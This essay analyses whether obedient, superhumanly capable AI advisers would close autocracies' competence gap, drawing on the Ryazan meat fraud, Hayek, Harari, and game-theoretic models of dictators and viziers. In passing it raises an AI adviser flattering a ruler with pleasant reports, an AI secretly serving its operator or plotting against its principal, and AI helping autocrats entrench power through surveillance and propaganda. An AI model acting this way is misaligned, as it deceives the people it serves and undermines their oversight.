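# Would superhumanly capable AI advisers remove the competence disadvantage of autocracies?

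## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free, competitive elections. Many autocracies have governed badly, and political scientists offer several explanations. Subordinates hide bad news from the ruler, who tends to choose them for loyalty over ability. He looks after the few people who keep him in power, and nobody can vote him out when he makes mistakes. Some of these are problems with the advice he gets, so an artificial intelligence that was more capable than any human adviser and obeyed only the ruler might fix them. Writers disagree about whether it would close the gap with democracies. Much depends on why autocracies govern badly, which a well-documented Soviet case can help explain.

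### The Ryazan meat campaign

In January 1959 the leaders of Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, promised to deliver 150,000 tons of meat to the state within the year. They had delivered 48,400 tons the year before. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to overtake the United States in meat production and needed a region to set an example. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party chief, had at first settled on 75,000 tons and telephoned Khrushchev to tell him. Three days later one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived in Ryazan and asked for double that amount, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. That December the region announced that it had kept its promise, and the national press celebrated.

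Real production was about 60,000 tons. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) reconstructs the fraud from party archives. Officials bought 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it in Moscow shops, for 237 million rubles. They recorded another 31,200 tons as cattle held back for fattening, counting some animals twice and inventing others. Rural cooperatives sold at least 16,800 tons of meat back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again as new. With the real output, this comes to 147,500 tons, very nearly the figure in the newspapers. The campaign left the region's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt, and the region lost hundreds of thousands of cattle. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal.

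Khrushchev had picked Ryazan because it had apparently tripled its milk output since 1953, but those figures were also false. Warnings reached Moscow. In the spring of 1959, ministry inspectors found deception on 11 state farms, but the inquiry stopped after Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow. In October, a senior statistician became suspicious because about 26,000 tons had appeared in under ten days, and sent two men to investigate, but Larionov had them recalled. The following April, a local procurement official wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. The official's district party secretary replied with a denial signed by more than sixty people.

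An alert statistician saw through the Ryazan fraud without superhuman intelligence. The problem was what happened to his suspicion afterwards. Khrushchev was not simply a victim, because the demand for a threefold increase came in his name and, according to Larionov's deputy for meat, he personally approved the dubious allowance for held-back cattle.

### Two kinds of autocracy

*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) defines autocracy by the absence of fair, reasonably competitive elections through which citizens choose those who make policy. In the book's data, a dictatorship that holds competitive elections still counts as a dictatorship until the ruling side loses one and lets the winner take office.

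In a personalist autocracy, one person or a very small group makes the decisions, without effective checks from a party, an army or a legislature. In an institutionalised autocracy, at least one of these bodies constrains the ruler. Geddes and colleagues explain how this constraint can work under military rule. Many officers command armed men, so together they can credibly threaten to oust a dictator who ignores them. If the officer corps is disciplined, they can also credibly promise to support him if he consults them, which gives him a reason to do so. Officers in an army divided into factions cannot credibly promise this, because junior officers may launch their own coup.

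How harsh a regime is and how far it concentrates power in one person are separate matters. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) describes the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as fully autocratic yet relatively institutionalised, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez kept some democratic features but concentrated power heavily in one man. Individual cases can be hard to classify. *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR* (Zelenin, 2012) says that by the late 1950s Khrushchev had in effect established a personal dictatorship. He could double a region's meat target by sending a messenger. But his colleagues were able to remove him in October 1964, when Leonid Brezhnev, one of the organisers, told him that Ryazan was his fault, so he was under some constraint, even if it took effect late. Statistical indicators have the same difficulty. The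 six measures of personalism compared in *The Personalist Penalty* agree only weakly with one another, and they differ on whether Mao's rule was personalist.

The competence penalty is the amount by which an autocracy's results fall short of a comparable democracy's because the autocracy makes worse decisions or corrects its mistakes more slowly. "Worse" means worse for the country, so a decision that enriches the ruler at public expense adds to the penalty. The penalty is narrower than the whole difference in income between the two kinds of state. Blattman and colleagues put that difference at about one percent of GDP in the first year after a democracy turns into a personalist autocracy, though they find a gap on only some measures.

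### Four failures

An information failure occurs when the ruler does not learn the facts because people hide or falsify them, as Larionov's officials did with their receipts. Fear is often the cause. Blattman and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", in which people who fear reprisals censor themselves and the ruler loses information he needs to survive. Soviet officials had reason to be cautious even on small subjects. Khrushchev told Latvia's minister of agriculture, "You do not love corn," and the minister lost his post shortly afterwards.

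In a judgment failure, the ruler has the facts, or could get them by asking, but he and his advisers draw the wrong conclusions. In 1954, when Khrushchev was about to plough up vast dry grasslands in the east, specialists in dry farming urged him to rotate crops and leave land fallow, but he followed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's advice to plough deep. Zelenin recounts that Khrushchev later had to concede that the specialists were right.

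Incentive failures are different because the ruler knows which policy is best for the country but gains by choosing another. A ruler whose survival depends on a few dozen generals and relatives may know that village clinics would do more good than contracts for these supporters, and still sign the contracts. UChicago Harris (2025), summarising the study by Blattman and his co-authors, explains that without institutional checks, leaders have weaker reasons to provide broad public benefits and stronger reasons to reward a narrow inner circle. It gives Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko as its example of the resulting decline.

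The last is correction failure, in which a mistaken policy or an unfit ruler stays in place because nobody can force a change. Khrushchev's drive against privately owned livestock brought a stream of angry letters to Moscow in 1959 and had its full impact only in 1962. Zelenin found that party officials had passed many of the complaints to the local bosses accused in them, and those bosses reported that they had dealt with the problem.

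An adviser directly affects only information and judgment, by finding things out and reasoning well about them. He cannot make the ruler resign or prefer clinics to contracts. He may have indirect effects, for instance by persuading the ruler that clinics would also make him safer, or by pointing out a mistake early enough that the ruler drops it. But these effects depend on the ruler's choices, as does the benefit of good judgment. In 1954, for example, Khrushchev heard out the dry-farming specialists and did the opposite of what they advised.

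### Three assumptions

The question presupposes that the AI is more capable than the best human advisers, obeys the ruler, and has access to the facts. Each of these assumptions rules out some possible answers.

Capability rules out the objection that the machine would be wrong too often to help, but it does not make the machine infallible. In 1963 a hard winter and a severe drought cut the Soviet grain harvest to 107.5 million tons, from 140.2 million the year before. No adviser could have prevented the bad weather, but a good one might have objected earlier that the state was releasing more grain than it took in, which reduced its reserves from 10.2 million tons in 1960 to 6.3 million in 1963.

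Obedience means that the AI does what a particular person wants and does not act on aims of its own. This excludes an AI that plots against the ruler or secretly serves the ministry or company that operates it. With an obedient AI, the ruler would no longer have to choose between able subordinates who might betray him and weaker ones who would not. Not everyone assumes that autocracies could have such an AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments will be unable to align autonomous AI with their values, and that their usual methods of control will fail because they cannot frighten a machine into confessing or complying. If that is right, the adviser in the question could never exist, and AI would make such regimes less secure.

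Even a fully obedient adviser may not be candid. In August 1959 a Central Committee official reported to Khrushchev that most letters from working people "fervently approved" his statements on banning livestock in towns. The official left out the letters from people who owned the animals, knowing, according to Zelenin, that Khrushchev would enjoy the version he got. Sycophancy means telling listeners what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A ruler who wants pleasant reports could get them from an obedient AI too. The question makes most sense if the ruler wants the truth, at least in private, which is a separate assumption from those about the AI.

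Access to the facts is the most generous of the three suppositions, because it assumes away the kind of fraud that happened in Ryazan. An AI that read only the region's returns in 1959 would have read forged receipts. It might well have flagged the October surge, as the statistician did, but somebody would still have had to go and count the cattle, and Larionov could get such people sent home. The facts can also be missing. When Khrushchev moved against livestock in towns, his agricultural analysts had no data on private plots there because the state had never collected any.

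How much officials lie also varies from place to place, for reasons a distant ruler cannot see. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region with a bullying party chief and the same pressure to deliver meat. Kirov's officials used the riskiest kind of fraud for less than 1,000 tons. Their chief sacked people so often that they never trusted one another enough to lie together, while Larionov had protected the same circle of men in Ryazan for years. An adviser with true access would have to detect the lies of a group like Larionov's.

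As of October 2026, no adviser meets all three conditions. Forecasting is probably the closest readily measurable proxy for capability, since events eventually show who was right. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed training AI systems to give accurate probabilities even where these contradict popular opinion, and supplying the forecasts to leaders, especially in crises. This proposal does not show that any system can already give better advice than an experienced minister, and high scores on tests with known answers would not show it either. Rulers ask questions such as whether a neighbour will fight or how a province will react to a new tax, and much of what determines the answers is not recorded anywhere.

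### Two meanings of "erase"

The claim that AI would remove autocracies' competence disadvantage can mean two things. In the absolute sense, it means that an autocracy with AI advisers would stop making avoidable mistakes. In the relative sense, it means that the autocracy would become as competent as democracies that have the same AI.

Reducing an autocracy's avoidable mistakes is different from removing its competence penalty, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an autocracy loses 10 units a year to avoidable mistakes: 3 from information failures, 2 from judgment, 3 from incentives and 2 from slow correction. A comparable democracy loses 1, 2, 1 and 1 respectively, for a total of 5. The competence penalty is the difference, 5. If only the autocracy gets an adviser that removes every information and judgment failure, its losses fall to 5 and the penalty disappears, although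 it still makes plenty of avoidable mistakes. If the democracy also gets the adviser, its losses fall to 2 and a penalty of 3 remains.

If the adviser works perfectly in both autocracies and democracies, the remaining penalty is the difference in incentive failures plus the difference in correction failures. The adviser reduces the penalty a lot if it came mostly from bad information, but only a little if it came from rulers who serve a clique and cannot be voted out. Adding the differences oversimplifies, because the failures make one another worse. Larionov's men lied partly because of what Khrushchev demanded, and exposing a lie helps only if someone then acts on it.

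The word "disadvantage" implies a comparison, so the relative reading fits the question better. The absolute reading also sets a standard that no democracy meets. It is still useful, because people who live under an autocracy benefit from fewer famines and failed harvests whether or not democracies gain more.

### What would count as an answer

Economic growth is the usual but rough measure of a government's competence. Geddes and colleagues point out that dictatorships include both the fastest-growing and the worst-managed economies, and that the information they publish about themselves may be deliberately inaccurate. Public health reflects ordinary people's lives more closely, and Blattman and colleagues use child mortality as one measure of whether a government provides public goods. Avoiding war should count too, because personalist rulers may invade a neighbour with a poor understanding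 of how hard it will resist. Nobody can observe an avoided war, so in practice the evidence has to be how often such regimes start wars.

The time taken to reverse a failed policy is the most direct measure of correction. The Ryazan fraud collapsed within a year of the announcement of success, but the livestock restrictions were still doing damage three years after their introduction. If AI advice worked as optimists hope, it should shorten delays like the second even where nobody can remove the ruler. Regime survival is not on the list, because an adviser that helped a ruler stay in office for another twenty years, with the same clinics unbuilt, would not have reduced the competence penalty.

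## The main arguments that AI would or would not close the gap

People lied to Khrushchev about how much meat Ryazan produced, but a ruler can be just as ignorant when everyone is honest. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained why in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Several arguments about AI and autocracy either rest on his explanation or are attempts to refute it.

Hayek was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a planning board with enough information could run an entire economy by setting prices and production targets. He replied that no board could ever have that information. Much of it consists of small facts about a particular time and place, such as which lorries will travel half empty tomorrow or where a shopkeeper can find spare stock when a delivery fails. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it goes out of date before anyone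 could collect it. Some of it is tacit, meaning the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. A baker may know by touch when dough is ready but be unable to write down the rule. Hayek concluded that decisions should be made by the people who know the local circumstances.

This problem comes more from central planning than from autocracy. An elected planning board would have it too, while a dictator who left farms and shops alone would mostly avoid it. It adds to the competence disadvantage of autocracies only to the extent that they make more decisions centrally than democracies do, as the Soviet Union did.

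### Harari's reversal

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) warned in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. He treats governments as systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions over many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In a passage that Democracy Digest reprinted under the same title, he writes that democracies usually did better in the late twentieth century because they were far better at processing information. He told National Geographic that this was because dictatorships were less efficient with the technology of that century.

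AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it improves with more data. DW's *Will AI bring about the end of the world?* (2018) quotes an example from his book in which whoever ignores privacy and puts the records of a billion people in one database ends up with much better algorithms. If this is right, concentrating information becomes an advantage instead of a handicap.

Harari's argument addresses information failures, and also judgment failures where a ruler's staff misread the facts because there were too many of them. Its doubtful premise is that Moscow went wrong because nobody could read all the returns. AI could fix that problem, but the Ryazan returns were forged, and a bigger database of forged returns would not have helped much. Harari's account fits an honest but overloaded central government better than one deceived by its own officials. He writes only that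 AI "may" shift the advantage towards autocracies, and he has since warned that it could turn dictators into puppets.

### A model of when the centre should decide

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, study central control using a model of a firm. In a café chain, for example, headquarters and two local managers each decide how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the income by a standard rule called the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café could earn something without headquarters, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. The model compares how much the firm produces in total under central and local ownership.

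The answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the fraction of that value she could realise on her own, between 0 and 1. In the sharing rule, what she produces with headquarters alone has a weight of 1/6, and what she produces by herself has a weight of 1/2. Central ownership therefore gives her λ/6 from the partnership and nothing from working alone, while local ownership gives her 1/6 + α/2. The remaining term is the same in both cases. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

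λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. If a manager could realise half the value by herself (α = 0.5), headquarters should own her café when coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 2.5.

Hayek's point applies when a café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager has. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, it cannot use the other café. Headquarters and that manager then gain nothing from central ownership, so the managers should own the cafés. AI can reverse this result by codifying the knowledge, turning it into data that headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that pick up experts' unspoken habits from transcripts and eye-tracking. Once the knowledge is transferable,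 the first condition applies again.

A second obstacle is that headquarters can only think about so much at once. With N managers and a headquarters able to process K of their cafés, the condition for central ownership becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With five cafés and α = 0.4, central ownership is sure to be better only once coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 8 if headquarters can process just one café, or by more than 1.6 if it can process all five. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can process, so it favours the centre even where all the knowledge was already written down.

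Retailers were centralizing decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to head office by satellite in 1987, and its central staff took over deciding what each shop stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the rising share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms, from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This trend fits their model, but it does not test what far more capable AI would do.

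A state differs greatly from a café chain. The model assumes that the parties jointly choose the arrangement that yields the largest total income, whereas a ruler chooses for his own benefit, so the model leaves out incentive failures. It also assumes that knowledge arrives undistorted once somebody has codified it. The number of cattle in Ryazan was easy to codify, but Moscow got it from officials who knew that their careers depended on what they reported. Walmart's headquarters, by contrast, gets its sales figures from the tills. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves write that the political danger of centralisation depends less on centralisation than on whether those in power are accountable.

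### What remains local

Even with very capable AI, some knowledge may stay local. People on the spot notice facial expressions and tones of voice that no sensor records. Rare events leave little data to learn from, and some people's tastes are too unusual to predict from other people's. Distance also matters when decisions have to be fast. A signal takes about 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must steer itself. Law or public opinion may also require a human judge or doctor to decide.

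Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect all of this to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though they allow that local decision-making may keep an advantage in turbulent times. But many of a ruler's most important decisions are rare cases, such as whether to start a war or how to respond to an unknown disease. An adviser that reasons well from few examples would help with these decisions, and the premise of the question is that the ruler has one.

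Other knowledge does not exist until people are free to act. Before Hayek, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that genuine prices for machines and factories cannot form unless people privately own and trade them. An AI could estimate what the price would have been, perhaps very well, but nobody could check the estimate against a real sale. Similarly, a ruler who forbids elections can have his AI predict how people would have voted, but he cannot check the prediction against a real election.

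### Feedback from a silenced population

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI would make autocracies worse informed. They start from the premise that every government needs to learn whether its policies worked. Democracies learn from votes, opposition parties and the press. These sources are often wrong, but there are many of them and they contradict one another. Autocracies suppress these sources, and machine learning looks like a substitute because it seems to reveal what the public thinks without letting people say it openly.

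Such software learns by comparing its guesses with data, and an autocratic regime shapes both the data and the definition of a good result. Suppose the police use arrest records to decide where to patrol. The software sends more officers to districts with many arrests, they arrest more people there, and the new records seem to confirm that the software was right. Residents of a democracy can protest with some chance of success, but in an autocracy nobody can safely point out the bias that officials and the software share. Farrell and colleagues argue that AI therefore adds to both information and correction failures, and conclude that the more a regime relies on machine learning, the further its picture of the world drifts from reality.

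Their evidence is too weak for their conclusion. They cite China's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi Jinping had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. He later acknowledged that officials had pushed villagers out of their homes and into city flats to improve the figures. This is a good example of officials cheating on a target, but they could have done it without software. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) concedes that the earlier article made "plausibility claims" and turns to a better test by Eddie Yang.

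Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that censorship software learns badly from people who censor themselves, because they avoid the language it is supposed to recognise. More posts of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

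This counts against Harari's premise that the state with the most data gets the best algorithms. It is less clear that it counts against an AI adviser. Yang tested whether software could spot dangerous posts, a much narrower task than finding out why a harvest failed. Yang also found that the software did better once it had information from outside the regime's control, and a capable adviser would look for such information.

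### Systems that reason and investigate

Farrell and colleagues' description of AI is out of date. In 2022 they could fairly say that software that finds patterns in data did not apply lessons from one setting to another without human engineers. In January 2026 Dario Amodei reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems and writing much of the code at Anthropic, the AI company he heads. He expects "powerful AI" that would be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work on its own for days or weeks.

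Such a system could avoid the policing loop. It could test whether a district has many arrests because it has many criminals or many policemen. It could check Ryazan's meat deliveries against feed purchases, rail traffic and satellite pictures of the pastures. The part of the argument about software confirming its own output is therefore weak when applied to an AI that looks for evidence against its own conclusions.

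The part about silence is more convincing. Amodei thinks powerful AI could read billions of conversations and list the people who disagree with the government, even if they never say so. It may be able to, but the ruler would have little way of telling in advance whether the list was accurate, because only a crisis shows what frightened people would do in one.

The ruler also still chooses the questions, even if the AI knows the facts. If he asks how a region can triple its meat deliveries, an obedient AI may work hard on that and never mention that the target is absurd. A regional chief like Larionov might also cut the AI off from cameras and accounts, but assuming that it has access to the facts rules this out.

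### Wasteful competition for information

The economics blogger Noah Smith has suggested another way for autocracies to catch up: democracies could get worse. He says he does not believe this, and *A theory of information, by Noah Smith* (Cowen 2024) quotes both the core of the idea and that disclaimer. Programmable Mutter's *Dictators are plagued by information problems too* quotes and then disputes a longer version, which borrows from two theories of the stock market.

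In Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, investors must spend money to find out what a share is worth, so anything that makes this information cheaper makes the market work better. In Hirshleifer's theory, the information will come out soon anyway, but whoever gets it first can make money, so investors spend heavily on trying to be first and society gains nothing from it. Smith treats free speech and elections as markets for information. He suggests that they were worth their cost when information was expensive, but that when it is cheap they turn into contests that waste resources, and a regime that forbids the contests avoids the waste. His example of waste is the advice to new members of the US House of Representatives to spend four hours a day raising funds.

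In Smith's theory, the autocratic penalty narrows because democracies lose more, while the four failures inside an autocracy remain. The theory also needs Hirshleifer's assumption that the truth comes out by itself, which is reasonable for a listed company's profits but much less so for a province's performance. Officials in Ryazan, for example, kept the truth hidden even though it was easy to find.

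Farrell replies in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, that China has contests too. Drawing on a book by Jeremy Wallace, one of his co-authors on *Spirals of Delusion*, he describes how promotion depended largely on a few figures, above all economic growth. Officials concentrated on what Beijing measured and neglected the rest. They falsified statistics, shut down channels for complaints and fought officials in other provinces over valuable commodities. They also had reason to build housing that nobody needed, since they would probably have moved to a better post before anyone had to deal with the debt. This undermines the assumption that closed societies avoid the waste, but Farrell accepts that the system may have brought real growth, and that American contests may still waste more than Chinese ones, because nobody has compared them properly.

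### Copies in place of officials

Chinese officials falsify figures for the sake of their own careers. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines managers with no careers of their own. In his example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would all have the same goals, so there would be no principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe what they do or know. A central AI would also take in what every copy had seen, whereas the human Pichai sees filtered reports. Patel said he was only 25% sure that this was roughly right.

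If a state worked like that, AI copies replacing Larionov's officials would have sent Moscow the true figure of about 60,000 tons. This would address information failures where they begin, but it is a far bigger change than hiring an adviser, because the AI would run the administration.

The most important difference between a state and a firm here is how their plans are tested. Patel himself argues that planning inside a firm needs an outside test, which profits and losses provide, and that a firm that grows too large may drift away from market demand. Democracies have elections as one such test, but an autocracy has to wait for revolts or lost wars, which come late and do great damage. Copies might make this worse, since they could all make the same mistake in every province at once, leaving no province to serve as a comparison, as Kirov did for Ryazan.

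Patel also expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers, who would have all the information, and the shareholders, who would have almost none. A ruler would be in the shareholders' position. Assuming an obedient AI removes this problem by definition but leaves open how to solve it. Copies can also replace only the people who work for the state, so other people would still have reason to hide things from it, as a farmer does when he expects to lose his cow.

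In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel discussed central planning with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped him develop the essay on firms. Besiroglu said AI might make planning work better because sensors everywhere could send information to one place for processing, and because the planner could be a vastly larger model than the AI workers it directs, whereas human chiefs do not have bigger brains than their staff. Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, which matters less if one can choose what the workers want. But Besiroglu also said that an economy full of AI would be more complicated to plan. Patel illustrated this by saying that Apple, with its present computers, might manage ancient Uruk's economy very well but could not manage today's world economy. Erdil guessed that central planning would probably still not be the best arrangement, and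 thought nobody had worked the question out in detail.

### A "virtual Bismarck"

Amodei comes closest to describing the adviser the question assumes. He suggests that a data centre full of AI systems, each more capable than any human statesman, could advise a country or an individual on geopolitical strategy. He calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century statesman who unified Germany. He assumes that better strategic thinking gets better results in diplomacy, war, research and economic policy, and that such an AI would think better than any human strategist. If so, a ruler who controlled such an AI and took its advice would make fewer errors of judgment.

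Both premises are plausible for an AI as capable as the question assumes, though Amodei gives the idea only a short paragraph and offers no cases. But a ruler might not ask the AI for help governing better. Amodei lists the strategist as one of four tools that could entrench an autocracy, along with autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda, and the first job he imagines for it is to make the other three work better. That would make a ruler more powerful without improving public services such as health care.

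Amodei wants democracies to have such strategists too. He worries that one country, most of all China, could pull ahead and stay ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. But a democracy could also pull ahead this way, which would widen the competence gap. In the invented example from the previous section, the autocracy loses 10 units a year to avoidable mistakes and the democracy loses 5. If only the democracy had a perfect adviser, its losses would fall to 2 and the autocracy's competence penalty would rise from 5 to 8.

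## Formal models of advice to a dictator, with human and machine advisers

Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" is useful to a ruler because Amodei assumes that it serves the ruler's interests. Human advisers have interests of their own, and economists and political scientists have used game theory to study the consequences. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, what each one knows, the order in which they act and what each stands to gain. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Such models cannot show how often rulers get bad advice, but their assumptions are explicit, so a modeller can replace the human adviser with an obedient machine and see which results change.

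### The dictator's dilemma as a game

Wintrobe argued that a feared ruler does not know what people think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, illustrate this with the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu. In 1968, crowds in a Bucharest square cheered him when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989, he spoke from a balcony in the same square to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara, and the crowd jeered. A film of the event shows his shock, and he was dead within four days. Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, the more reason he has to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues reply that this does not follow automatically, because the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt.

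The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. First, both see a public sign of support, such as a crowd applauding. A popular ruler always gets applause, and an unpopular one is more likely to get it the more repressive the regime is. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is less burdensome for him in a more repressive regime. Finally, the opposition sees what he did and decides whether to challenge him, which is burdensome for the opposition. The ruler falls only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge.

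If the crowd does not applaud, everyone knows that he is unpopular, so he mobilises. If it does applaud, the chance that he really is popular is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability, before anyone hears the crowd, that the ruler is popular, and f is the probability that a crowd applauds an unpopular ruler. Fear raises f, so applause is weaker evidence of popularity in a frightened country.

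Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 40% and that the opposition challenges the ruler only if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular. In a mild regime with f at 20%, applause makes him 77% likely to be popular, so the opposition does not challenge him and he has no dilemma. In a harsher regime with f at 50%, applause makes him only 57% likely to be popular, so the opposition will challenge him unless he mobilises. If mobilising would take away half of what power is worth to him, he does better to gamble on the 57%, and he sometimes loses, as Ceauşescu did. In a very harsh regime with f at 90%, where mobilising takes away only a tenth of the value of power, he mobilises every time, even though in 43% of these cases he is popular and does not need to. As repression increases, his chance of surviving after applause falls from 100% to 57% and then returns to 100%, so Wintrobe's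 conclusion holds for only part of the range.

The middle case is dangerous because the ruler is as ignorant as the opposition. An AI that told only him whether he was popular would let him mobilise only when he had to. With the same figures, he would never fall, and he would keep the full value of power 57% of the time and half of it 43% of the time. His average would rise from 57% to 79%. But this assumes that the AI can judge the mood of a frightened population. Only the ruler gains, since nothing in the model makes the country better governed.

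Gehlbach and colleagues regard the dilemma as largely a problem of what the opposition believes, and private advice to the ruler does not convince anyone else. Elections with some real competition can convince the opposition, because a victory discourages challengers even if they know that rulers sometimes win by fraud. In the 2024 version of the paper, rulers who can hold such elections choose more repression if a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build. If rulers can choose the level of repression fairly freely, elections replace some of it. In the published article, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) emphasise that manipulating information can allow more repression.

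### Why a ruler might hire a weaker vizier

Ceauşescu misread a crowd, but a ruler can also be lied to by the adviser he appointed to warn him. Gehlbach credits *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. A clever vizier is dangerous because he can tell when a betrayal would succeed. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) incorporates a similar game into a longer one.

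The players are a ruler, his lieutenant and a challenger. In each period the ruler is either vulnerable or safe, and he does not know which. He appoints a lieutenant and can choose how competent he is. If a challenger appears, the lieutenant receives a signal about the danger and learns how large a reward the challenger would give him, which the ruler cannot see. The lieutenant then recommends either costly precautions or none, and the ruler follows his advice. The ruler loses office only if he is vulnerable and has taken no precautions.

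In this model, even a poor lieutenant never misses a real danger. He is poor because he also raises false alarms, and his uncertainty keeps him loyal. If he hides a real danger, the ruler falls and he collects the reward. If the alarm was false, the ruler survives and punishes him. So he betrays the ruler only if the reward is larger than:

w + (1 − θ) × ((1 − v) / v) × (w + x)

In this formula, w is the lieutenant's wage, x is the punishment, v is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and θ is the lieutenant's competence, from 0 to 1. If the wage is 1, the punishment is 3 and v is 20%, a lieutenant with θ = 0.5 raises a false alarm in half of the safe periods. Only one in three of his alarms is real, so he needs a reward of more than 9 to betray the ruler. A perfectly competent lieutenant needs a reward of only more than 1. Harsher punishment does not deter a perfectly competent lieutenant,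 because he betrays the ruler only when he is sure of succeeding. To prevent betrayal, the ruler could raise his wage or hire someone less competent instead.

The dictator hires a less competent lieutenant when he is more likely to be vulnerable, when losing office would be worse for him, and when precautions burden him so little that he can tolerate false alarms. This result depends on the assumption that the same knowledge makes a lieutenant useful and lets him judge when treason is safe.

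Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, looks at a subordinate's prospects elsewhere. In each period the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. An able minister whom the next ruler would also employ has less to lose if the current ruler falls than a mediocre one who might never find another post. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the right-hand man can try to take the ruler's place through a palace or military coup.

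### Replacing the vizier with a machine

An obedient AI is not motivated by rewards, a job under the next ruler, or the chance to take power, so the ruler no longer faces a trade-off between an adviser's competence and loyalty.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a plot against the ruler arises in 20% of years. A weak vizier misses half of the plots, so the ruler falls in 10% of years. An able vizier misses only a tenth of them, so undetected plots bring the ruler down in 2% of years. But the able vizier betrays the ruler in half of the plots he detects, which brings the ruler down in another 9% of years. The total is 11%, so the ruler prefers the weak vizier. A machine that detects plots as well as the able vizier and never betrays the ruler would reduce the risk to 2%.

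Other people might turn the machine against him, for instance those who maintain it. If they can do this in a share q of the plots it detects, his risk in any year is:

2% + 18% × q

This risk reaches the weak vizier's 10% at q = 44%. The same threshold applies to the able vizier, so the ruler would have preferred him to the weak one if he sold out in fewer than 44% of the plots he detected. The machine's advantage therefore depends on whether it is harder to turn than a man. The threshold falls if the weak vizier is more competent. If he missed only a quarter of the plots, the ruler would fall in 5% of years, and would be safer with him than with the machine once other people could turn the machine in more than 17% of detected plots.

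The example covers only plots. A ruler who hires a weak adviser for safety also gets weak advice about harvests and wars, so the country might gain from a machine adviser even if the ruler were no safer. In Egorov and Sonin's version, a better adviser also reduces needless precautions. With a perfectly competent and loyal adviser, a ruler who is vulnerable 20% of the time takes precautions only 20% of the time. With a loyal lieutenant of θ = 0.5, he would take them 60% of the time if he always faced a challenger.

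None of these figures is an estimate for a real country. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called the vizier model a "toy model", which is helpful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, Egorov and Sonin (2024) warn that a game between a dictator and one subordinate is no closer to a real dictatorship than a game between an employer and an employee is to a large firm. A real ruler has many advisers who watch one another, which may make treason harder than in the model, but they may also deceive him together, as Larionov's men did.

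### When repression makes the advice worse

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* mainly adds that a ruler's fear of losing office depends partly on what he did to earlier opponents. The game repeats indefinitely, and after each struggle for power the winner decides whether to repress the loser. A repressed loser suffers badly and cannot come back, and the next challenge may take longer to arrive. But the winner then has a reputation for repression, which later challengers take into account.

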